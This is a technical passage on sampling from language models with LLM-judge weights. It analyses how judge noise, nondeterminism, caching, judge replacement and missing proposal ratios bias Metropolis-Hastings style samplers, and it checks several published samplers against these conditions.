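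The noise is also uneven. When the judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* picked the better of two answers, 14 percent of votes on average went against the majority for that question. But GPT-4o-mini never changed its vote on 8 of the 29 questions, while more than a fifth of its votes were in the minority on another 8. In the sycophancy test at temperature 0.5, at least half the responses got the same score five times, so the standard deviation of the others must have averaged at least 1.2. Two thirds of the responses were extreme cases, where a judge has little room to vary. This unevenness tilts exponentiated ratings toward outputs with erratic scores.

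Tiwari's numbers are harder to interpret. LLaMA-3-8B's scores varied on only 8 of the 300 answers, so its average standard deviation of 0.277 points on a 100-point scale implies an average of about 10 points for those eight. The judge may be erratic on a few answers, but a fault that affects any answer on 1 percent of calls would also show up in about 9 of 300 answers. Three scores per answer can't distinguish these explanations; someone would have to score those eight answers many more times. The difference matters because redrawing scores is nearly harmless if a rare fault affects all outputs alike, but can be very harmful if the fault is concentrated in a few.

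None of these studies tests whether calls are independent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* assumes its 50 calls are interchangeable raters. Sunkavalli comes closest, having every judge score 12 fixed essays at temperature zero at up to three points during the study. These checks found no shift in the scores, but they were designed to detect a change in the model and could miss weaker dependence between calls. A more direct test would score the same outputs in several sessions and check whether scores agree more closely within a session than between sessions.

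### Why temperature zero can still vary

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same score. In practice, scores vary less at zero but often still vary. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95 percent of the time at temperature zero and as little as 70 percent of the time at temperature 1.

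In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, setting the temperature to zero cut the share of minority votes from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini but only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. The main protocol shuffles the order of the two answers, so if the temperature-zero runs did too, some of the remaining minority votes may come from order bias. Single scores also vary. The standard deviation of about 0.05 in *MÖVE* came from GPT-4o Mini at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. In Sunkavalli's audit, one judge became deterministic at temperature zero, while the mid-priced and premium models kept roughly 40 to 55 percent of their variance.

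The variation arises because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a request's result can depend on its batch even when the computation is perfectly repeatable for any given batch. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and everything the judge writes afterwards may then differ.

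Sending requests one at a time doesn't fully solve the problem. Many servers save the intermediate computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) finds that this reuse can change the answer even when requests are sent alone, because it leaves the server fewer tokens to process in one pass.

Serving software can remove the batch effect with routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one such system. These routines are slower. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single request for a repeatable answer forced its whole batch through them and cut the server's output by 56 percent.

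The variation left at temperature zero depends on other users' traffic. A text's average score may therefore differ between busy and quiet periods, so there may be no single weight for the chain to preserve. Successive calls may also share the same conditions, in which case they aren't independent. None of these studies measures the size of either effect on a judge's scores.

Temperature zero also changes the weight. Suppose a judge answers with a single token and, at temperature 1, approves output A with probability 0.8 and output B with probability 0.4. At temperature zero it always approves A and always rejects B, so a sampler that should return A and B at odds of 2:1 never returns B.

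Averages over many texts can hide such changes. For all 11 judges that Sunkavalli tested at both settings, the average score at temperature zero was within 9 points out of 1,000 of the average at 0.7. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2's average marking error barely changed between temperatures 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Individual scores could still have moved by much more. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling makes judges less accurate, but the drop for each of their three models was at most about one standard deviation between ordinary runs.

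### Frozen scores

When a deterministic judge or a cache freezes the scores, the chain targets exactly the distribution defined by the first scores. In the running example, A gets a frozen score of 1 or 3 with equal chance. A score of 1 gives A 1/2 of the sample, and a score of 3 gives it 3/4. The average over many runs is 0.625, below the intended 0.667, because a score that is too high raises A's share by less than a score that is too low reduces it. A longer run only brings A's share closer to 1/2 or 3/4.

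A retained score lasts for only one visit to an output, though the code for it looks similar to a cache. Over a long run, A therefore gets both high and low scores, whereas a cache keyed by text gives it the same score on every visit.

The two therefore differ only when the same text is generated more than once. Long drafts written from scratch almost never repeat, so adding a cache changes almost nothing. Short answers often repeat, and a chain of small edits can return to an earlier version.

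Frozen scores do less harm when the target spreads over many texts. Suppose A is a hundred different texts with a combined probability of 1/2, and each gets its own independent frozen score of 1 or 3. Their average score will be close to 2, so together they make up about 0.667 of the sample, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 between runs. But a text frozen at 3 appears three times as often as one frozen at 1, although both should be equally common. This matters to someone who cares about particular texts, but may not to someone measuring how often the model produces a certain kind of text. The calculation assumes unbiased weights and independent errors. A deterministic judge that overrates every long answer makes the same mistake in all of them, so the errors don't cancel.

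Caching distorts sampling more when the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts. If a judge approves a text with probability 0.8, the cache stores a rejection in a fifth of runs and permanently excludes the text. When the judge's vote between two outputs decides each move, a cache keyed by the pair makes the same output win every time. In a chain with only two outputs, the program moves to the winner and stays there.

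A cache can also break a program that is meant to redraw scores. The program requests a new score at every comparison but gets the old one back, so it runs a frozen chain without any error message. Sending the same random seed with every request has nearly the same effect, because the judge then makes the same random choices whenever it gets the same prompt. Turning off the cache for judge calls fixes the cache problem, as does including the step number in the cache key so that each call has its own entry. The second option still lets a program resume after a crash with the correct retained score.

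A program can also store a better score by averaging several first. If it averages ten scores of A, A's share averages 0.663 over runs instead of 0.625. This makes sense when there are few texts and each comes back often, since the program makes the ten calls only once for each text.

### When the judge changes during a run

Companies that host models sometimes replace a model while keeping its name. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays, and the average score changed every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores that averaged 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5's, while the average from Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points higher than Nova Lite's. The smallest change was 19 points. The original Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study. The models in these pairs had different names, but a chain would face the same kind of shift if its judge were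 replaced under the same name.

Consider the 133-point drop, which is 1.33 points on a 10-point scale, and weights of exp(S), where S is the rating. How much harm it does depends on how the program handles scores:

- With retained scores, the current output has a score from the old judge, and every proposal gets one from the new judge. The drop multiplies each acceptance ratio by 0.26, so the chain may stay where it is almost four times as long as it should. Once it moves, all its scores come from the new judge and the drop cancels.
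- With redrawn scores, the new judge scores both outputs, so the drop cancels immediately.
- With a cache, every text that the old judge scored keeps an advantage of almost four to one over every text that it didn't, for the rest of the run.

A new judge may also rank outputs differently, which changes the target distribution. The combined outputs from before and after the switch then aren't a sample from either target. The best response is to start a new chain with the new judge, which can begin from the current output once it has been rescored.

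A program can detect a switch by regularly rescoring a fixed set of texts. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86 percent of the time, while the 19-point shift required about 100. This check compares average scores, so it can miss a change in how the judge ranks texts if the average stays the same.

### What averaging cannot fix

Combining several calls sometimes makes a judge more accurate. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's test on summaries, the majority of three verdicts was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a single verdict. But more calls don't correct systematic errors. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) found very high agreement between repeated calls at temperature 1 and attributed it to stable scoring patterns, "correct or not".

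A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. LLaMA-3-8B was the more consistent of Tiwari's two judges, yet it scored answers 23 points too high on average, compared with 9.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.28. The nine human raters agreed closely with one another, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the mismatch between LLaMA's scores and theirs.

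The largest effect in Sunkavalli's audit was severity, meaning how strict a judge is overall. The most lenient model scored the Brazilian essays 30 points above the human reference, and the strictest scored them 189 points below it. Repeating the calls does not remove this gap. With weights of exp(βS), a gap that is the same for every output doesn't matter, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor.

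Other weights are more sensitive. If the program uses the score itself as the weight, two essays that deserve 700 and 500 should appear at odds of 1.4:1, but a judge that takes 189 points off both makes the odds 1.64:1. Pass marks are worse still. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite failed essays that the human reference passed, and these made up 56 percent of all essays. Correcting its average with 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10 percent, but another 16 percent then passed when they should have failed.

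Exponentiated ratings are vulnerable to errors that differ between outputs. Sunkavalli separates the variation between repeated calls, which has a standard deviation of 43 points, from a judge's consistent tendency to like particular essays more or less than the other judges do, which has a standard deviation of 59. The combined standard deviation is 73 points with one call. Averaging three calls reduces it to 64, and no number of calls can bring it below 59. On a 10-point scale with β = 1, an error of 59 points out of 1,000 multiplies or divides an essay's weight by 1.8. These figures exclude errors that all 12 judges share, which may be considerable, since no judge's scores had a correlation above 0.56 with the human scores.

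Some judges also use too little of the scale, overrating weak texts and underrating strong ones. If a judge halves all score differences, the sampler behaves as though β were half as large, and doubling β corrects this. But the user has to measure the shrinkage for each task. In Sunkavalli's most careful check, on four sets of English essays, scores were compressed on two sets, not compressed on the third, and stretched on the fourth.

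### Reading the score from token probabilities

A program with access to the judge's token probabilities may not need repeated calls. If the judge answers immediately with a single token, one call gives the probability of every possible rating. For example, if the probabilities are 0.5 for a 7, 0.3 for an 8 and 0.2 for a 9, the average rating is 7.7, and the program can use exp(7.7β) as the weight. Because it averages before exponentiating, erratic ratings no longer get an advantage. There is also no sampling noise, so it doesn't matter whether the program retains, redraws or freezes the score. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe an earlier version of this idea in the evaluation method G-Eval, which sampled GPT-4 twenty times and combined the ratings according to their probabilities.

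Reading the rating's token probabilities doesn't work if the judge reasons in writing first, because it removes only the randomness in choosing the final token. If the reasoning leads to a near-certain 5 half the time and a near-certain 9 the other half, the probabilities still give 5 or 9, with as much noise as the rating itself. The method is also more complicated when a score takes several tokens, as a number out of 1,000 may, or when the interface shows only the few most probable tokens.

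Numerical effects remain even when the judge writes no reasoning. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times on four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, changing the other requests in the batch. About 90 percent of the token probabilities they tracked hardly moved, and roughly 1 percent varied by as much as 5 percentage points. The 90 percent figure overstates stability, because most of those tokens had probabilities near zero and so had little room to vary. The variation was largest for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, so a judge's probability of "yes" on a borderline text could shift by a few points between calls. With retained scores, these shifts leave the target distribution unchanged if they are independent between calls and average zero for every text.

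## Published language-model samplers checked against the conditions

Of four published samplers for language models, two use the complete Metropolis-Hastings ratio with scores that don't vary between calls. Karan and Du sample from a sharpened version of a model's own distribution, and *QUEST* (Faria, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) samples translations. The other two use noisy scores and omit part of the ratio, and that omission can make a sampler miss its target distribution even with a perfect judge. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* evolves training problems, and *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) searches for plain-English rules that explain a dataset.

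| Sampler | Intended target | Proposal | Current output's score | Missing from the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karan and Du | p(x)⁴ | New ending for the current text | Exact, from token probabilities | Nothing |
| Faria and colleagues | exp(βr(x)), with or without p(x) | New ending for the current text | Fixed output of a learned metric | Nothing |
| *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* | p(x) exp(βr(x)) | Revision by an LLM | Noisy, retained | Base and proposal probabilities |
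| Zhang and colleagues | p(x) times the likelihood of the data | Revision by an LLM | Noisy, redrawn | Base and proposal probabilities |

### Power sampling

Karan and Du's power sampling targets a distribution proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the probability of text x under the base model. With α = 4, as in their main experiments, a text that is twice as probable as another under the base model is sixteen times as probable under the target.

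This differs from low-temperature sampling, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose a model starts with "a" 40 percent of the time and then has only one way to finish. Otherwise it starts with "b" and finishes in one of two equally likely ways. The three texts have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the target is proportional to the fourth power of these probabilities, the text starting with "a" has a 61 percent chance under the target. Sampling at temperature 1/4 produces that text only 16 percent of the time, because "b" is the more likely first token.

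To correct for this difference, the program cuts the current text at a random position, has the model write a new ending at temperature 1/4, and accepts or rejects the result. The acceptance ratio includes the probability of proposing the old ending from the new text. At this temperature the ratio has a simple meaning, because dividing p(x)⁴ by the probability of writing x at temperature 1/4 leaves

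$$\prod_{t} \sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t})^4,$$

where v runs over the vocabulary. Each factor is 1 if the model is certain of the next token and small if it is unsure. In the example, the second factor is 1 after "a" and 1/8 after "b", so the rule favours "a" by 8 to 1. That turns odds of 0.2:1 into the required 1.6:1.

If the program chooses its cuts based on the text, the ratio needs another factor. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* gives this factor as the probability of choosing the same cut in the proposal, divided by the probability of choosing it in the current text. Without it, the target is no longer stationary.

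Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 49.6 to 74.8 percent, close to the 78.5 percent that reinforcement learning achieved. But low-temperature sampling alone reached 69.0 percent, so the accept-reject steps added less than 6 of the 25 points. They added more on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, where the base model scored 21.3 percent, low-temperature sampling 58.5 percent and power sampling 73.2 percent.

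### QUEST and the missing base model

Faria and colleagues propose new endings in a similar way, but their weights come from COMETKiwi-XL, a model trained to predict human ratings of translations. It always gives the same translation the same score, so its errors don't average out. When they translated between English and German or Russian, average quality on automatic metrics kept rising as the chain ran longer, while drawing more independent translations left it unchanged.

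Their main target, exp(βr(x)), leaves out p(x). It gives every string of tokens a positive weight, and meaningless strings vastly outnumber translations. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10¹³⁵ strings of 30 tokens. If scores lie between 0 and 1, nearly all of the target's probability falls on nonsense unless β is in the hundreds. With no limit on length, the weights add up to infinity, so the target distribution doesn't exist. Short runs still return good translations because the model almost never proposes nonsense.

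Faria and colleagues also describe a version that avoids the problem by including p(x) in the target. The model's probabilities then cancel and only the ratio of lengths remains, as in Faria and Smith's later sampler.

The algorithm as printed has a second flaw, which is that it adds a translation to the sample only after an acceptance and so omits the repeats that should follow rejections. In the running example with exact weights, this would lower A's share from 0.667 to 0.6, because the chain rejects proposals only when it is at A.

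### Why revisions need the reverse probability

The program can compute the proposal ratio when a model rewrites the end of a text, but this is much harder when the model receives the current text with an instruction to improve it.

Suppose a noiseless judge gives A a weight of 2 and B a weight of 1, and the base model produces both equally often, so A should make up two thirds of the sample. A reviser turns B into A with probability 0.9 and A into B with probability 0.3, and otherwise returns the text unchanged. If the program accepts with probability min(1, w(x')/w(x)), it moves from B to A with probability 0.9 and from A to B with probability 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.15. The odds of A to B are therefore 6:1, so A makes up 86 percent of the sample.

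The odds are three times too high because the reviser is three times as likely to turn B into A as the reverse, and the program in effect counts that preference as part of the weight. The full rule multiplies the acceptance ratio by q(x | x')/q(x' | x). For a move from A to B, this gives 1/2 × 0.9/0.3 = 1.5, so the program always accepts. For a move from B to A, it gives 2/3, so the program accepts with that probability. The chain then moves from A to B with probability 0.3 and from B to A with probability 0.6, which restores the odds of 2:1.

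Suppose the reviser, run without rejections, satisfies detailed balance for some distribution ρ(x). A chain that omits the proposal ratio then samples in proportion to ρ(x)w(x), which matches the intended target p(x)w(x) only if ρ is the base model's distribution p. Symmetric edits don't meet this condition because they make ρ uniform, so the chain samples in proportion to w(x) alone.

There may be no such ρ. *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) tests LLM agents for detailed balance and includes one for which it fails. As an extreme case, suppose a reviser always turns A into B, B into C and C into A, and that A, B and C have weights 1, 2 and 4. Without the proposal ratio, the program rejects only moves from C to A, three quarters of the time. The long-run shares are 1:1:4, so B appears no more often than A although its weight is twice as large. The full rule doesn't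 help here because it rejects every move that the reviser never reverses, and this reviser never reverses any.

Real revisers are less extreme, but they can have a tiny chance of restoring an earlier text word for word, so a chain that uses the correct acceptance ratio may hardly move.

Many interfaces also hide the probabilities that the ratio requires. *SMCEvolve* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives this reason for accepting or rejecting LLM-written programs on reward alone. Its prompts can also include other programs from any earlier point in the run, even rejected ones, so the proposal probability depends on more than the two programs being compared.

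### Noisy scores on top of a missing ratio

In *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, Deng, Wang and Wang use a reviser to create mathematics problems that another model, the solver, finds hard but not impossible. The reviser changes each problem's structure, for instance by combining conditions or inverting the question. The solver answers the new problem nine times, and the score is highest when about half of the answers agree. Apart from a penalty for near-duplicates, the program accepts the new problem with probability min(1, exp(10(S′ − S))), where S′ is the new problem's score and S is the current problem's score.

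Deng and his colleagues acknowledge that this rule is only approximate, but it handles the current problem's score correctly, since it draws nine fresh answers for every proposal and keeps the old score after a rejection. The remaining trouble with the scores, as they also point out, is that the weight depends on the score exponentially. A single answer can change the score by 0.22 and the weight by a factor of nine.

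We can calculate the size of this bias if we ignore the missing ratio and the penalty. Suppose the solver splits evenly between two answers on one problem, and splits 80 to 20 on another. The average scores are 0.73 and 0.39, so the first problem should appear 28 times as often as the second. But exponentiating the noisy scores multiplies the first problem's weight by 2.7 and the second's by 15, so the first appears only 5 times as often.

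The method still produced useful training problems. After three rounds, a Qwen3-4B solver averaged 47.6 percent on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.7 percent when the program skipped the revisions and 45.9 percent with R-Zero, a rival method that trains the problem writer. Across three solvers, the new method took 52 to 61 percent less time than R-Zero. Omitting the ratio also let the researchers use Claude Haiku 4.5 to write the problems, through an interface that doesn't provide token probabilities. With Haiku's problems, the average rose to 49.6 percent.

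The share of problems in the desired difficulty range rose from 51 to 69 percent, but this probably overstates the improvement, because the count uses the same noisy answers that guided the selection. The paper also proves that the solver becomes robust to changes in the mix of problems. That proof assumes independent, exact samples from the target, and the paper doesn't claim that a longer run would provide them.

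In Zhang and colleagues' sampler, one LLM applies a rule to the data, and another revises the rule after seeing its errors. The intended weight of a rule is the likelihood it gives to all 100 training examples. At each step, however, the program scores both the current rule and its revision on a new batch of only ten. The small batch makes the comparison noisy and also flattens the target distribution, because ten examples carry about a tenth of the evidence.

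In their classification tasks, each wrong prediction divides a rule's likelihood by 19. A perfect rule should therefore be 19⁵, or about 2.5 million, times as likely as a rule with five errors in 100 examples. But 58 percent of random batches contain none of those five examples. The two rules then tie, and the program accepts the worse one. Over all batches, it accepts the worse rule 60 percent of the time. If the reviser proposed both rules equally often, the perfect one would be only 1.7 times as common as the other.

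With small batches, a chain can get worse after it has found a strong rule, although Zhang and colleagues write that it never does. Their second algorithm reweights and resamples a population of rules, which it scores on the latest 40 examples. A random set of 40 would miss all five errors only 7 percent of the time.

With Llama-3-70B, ten 20-step chains with rejection had an average squared error of 1.00 on a linear regression task, compared with 8.68 for a single chain that accepted every revision. A control experiment isolated the effect of rejection by also running ten chains that accepted everything. On a task where the label depends on whether a sum of digits is even, accuracy was 97.2 percent with rejection and 75.0 percent without. But ten chains with rejection scored 90.6 percent on the same task in the main comparison and 76 percent in a third experiment, so this gap is weaker evidence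 for rejection than its size suggests. The regression results are more convincing, because the error was 2.09 without rejection and between 0.66 and 1.00 in all three experiments with it.

### Verifiers with fixed errors

Theoretical work on imperfect verifiers mostly treats the verifier as a fixed function that makes the same error every time it scores a given output. Its guarantees therefore cover systematic and frozen errors, but not fresh noise.

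*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* starts from guided generation. A value function V̂ estimates the average weight of the full texts that could follow from a partial text, and the program picks each token with probability proportional to its base probability times V̂ of the text with that token added. This samples the target exactly if the values are perfect, but small errors can build up. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, texts consist of the letters *a* and *b*, which should be equally common, but V̂ is 10 percent too high whenever the latest letter is *a*. The program therefore picks *a* 52.4 percent of the time, and for texts of 1,000 letters the total variation distance from the target is about 0.55.

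Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues propose a sampler, VGB, that can delete tokens as well as add them. At each step, it leaves the partial text u unchanged with probability 1/2, which guarantees convergence. Otherwise, it either adds a token to form u′, with probability proportional to the token's base probability times V̂(u′), or deletes the last token, with probability proportional to V̂(u).

Multiplying these quantities by the base model's probability of writing the partial text shows why deletion helps. The move from u to u′ and the move back then both have weight p(u′)V̂(u′), so detailed balance holds. Each text's long-run share is proportional to the total weight of the moves that connect it to other texts. A finished text x connects only to the text without its last token, so its share is proportional to p(x)V̂(x). If V̂ is exact for finished texts, they follow the target distribution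 no matter how wrong the values for partial texts are.

Intermediate errors then affect only the speed. For texts of H tokens, if every intermediate value is within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value, the number of steps grows like H²(1 + ε)⁴, up to logarithmic factors. A run is guaranteed only a 1/(8(1 + ε)H) chance of ending at a finished text, so the program may have to repeat it.

A second theorem allows values that are accurate only on average and final scores that are also estimates. Its guarantee is much weaker: most texts from the target keep at least some minimum fraction of their intended probability. For 32 tokens, with perfect values and a tenth of the target exempt from the guarantee, that fraction is about 1/15,000.

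Fresh noise breaks the detailed-balance argument, because the program would use one value of V̂(u′) to extend the text and another to delete the token again. Caching each value fixes this by making both steps use the same number. The cached errors in the intermediate values don't change the target distribution, as long as the final scores are exact. In an ordinary chain, caching noisy scores would distort the target.

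In one experiment, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function with the help of a trained value function. VGB came closer to the correct distribution of lengths than guided generation without deletion, with an average error of 69.8 (standard error 8.0) compared with 92.2 (standard error 6.6). On a bracket-matching task, no setting of two common methods beat VGB on both accuracy and diversity.

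Zhu and Lu measure the Bellman error at each step. The true value of a partial text equals the average value of its one-step extensions, and the Bellman error is how far the estimated values are from satisfying this equality. They prove that if the error is at most of order 1/T for texts of T steps, the computation needed for sampling grows only polynomially with T. With larger errors, it can grow exponentially in the worst case. The threshold is this strict because errors compound: over 1,000 steps, an error of 1 percent per step can grow to a factor of about 21,000, while an error of 0.1 percent grows to at most about 2.7. Estimated values within such a small constant factor of the true values also satisfy VGB's condition, provided the final scores are exact.

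Sequential Monte Carlo takes time that grows like T²/δ to get within total variation distance δ of the target. Generating one guided text at a time and correcting the results with Metropolis-Hastings takes time that grows like T³ but depends only logarithmically on δ, so it is better when high accuracy matters. Without the correction, this method can't reach arbitrary accuracy unless the reward model is perfect. Zhu and Lu's assumptions also concern fixed errors.

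### What a short run delivers

A chain that stops after a few dozen steps can still be far from its stationary distribution, even if that distribution is correct. If every proposal is a fresh draft from the base model, the chain can return only one of the drafts generated so far. Suppose half of the target's probability lies on texts that together make up one in 10,000 of the base model's drafts. Ten steps involve eleven drafts, counting the starting one, so the chance of returning one of these texts is at most 0.11 percent, whatever the judge and the acceptance rule.

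Published runs are often about this short. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* allows five proposals per problem, and Zhang and colleagues use 20 steps per chain. Karan and Du build a text in blocks of 192 tokens and take ten steps after adding each block. Two steps per block raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 3 to 4 points compared with none, and increasing from two to ten steps added at most another 3 to 4 points. Accuracy then stayed roughly level, but this doesn't show the chain had reached its target, since accuracy can level off while the distribution of texts is still changing.

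More steps also take more computation. Ten steps per block multiply the number of generated tokens by 8.8 on MATH-500, and the total grows with the square of the text's length. In *PreSTO*, Jiang, Theodoropoulos and Deng (2026) timed power sampling on programming problems. With 10 steps per block, it took 6.5 times as long as generating a single low-temperature answer, and with 30 it took 18.4 times as long. They sped it up by a median factor of 1.71 by generating several possible future proposals at once, which leaves the chain's transition probabilities unchanged.

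They also found that, depending on the dataset, 67 to 95 percent of the accept-reject decisions in these batches of possible futures were almost certain to go one way. Chance rarely affects such decisions, which fits the earlier finding that greedy hill climbing can explain much of power sampling's success.

VGB's experiments use short runs too, because the program stops at the first finished text. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias the output. Suppose every text is two tokens long and should open with A or B equally often, but V̂ is three times too high for A. Guided generation without deletion picks A 75 percent of the time. VGB picks A 60 percent of the time if it stops at the first finished text, and 50 percent only in a long run.

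Long runs are possible with small models and scores that take little computation. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of proposal as power sampling to estimate how often a model for children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. The model, TinyStories-8M, is small enough to generate millions of samples, and a readability formula supplies the score. If an LLM judge scored every proposal instead, a chain of a million steps would need at least a million judge calls.
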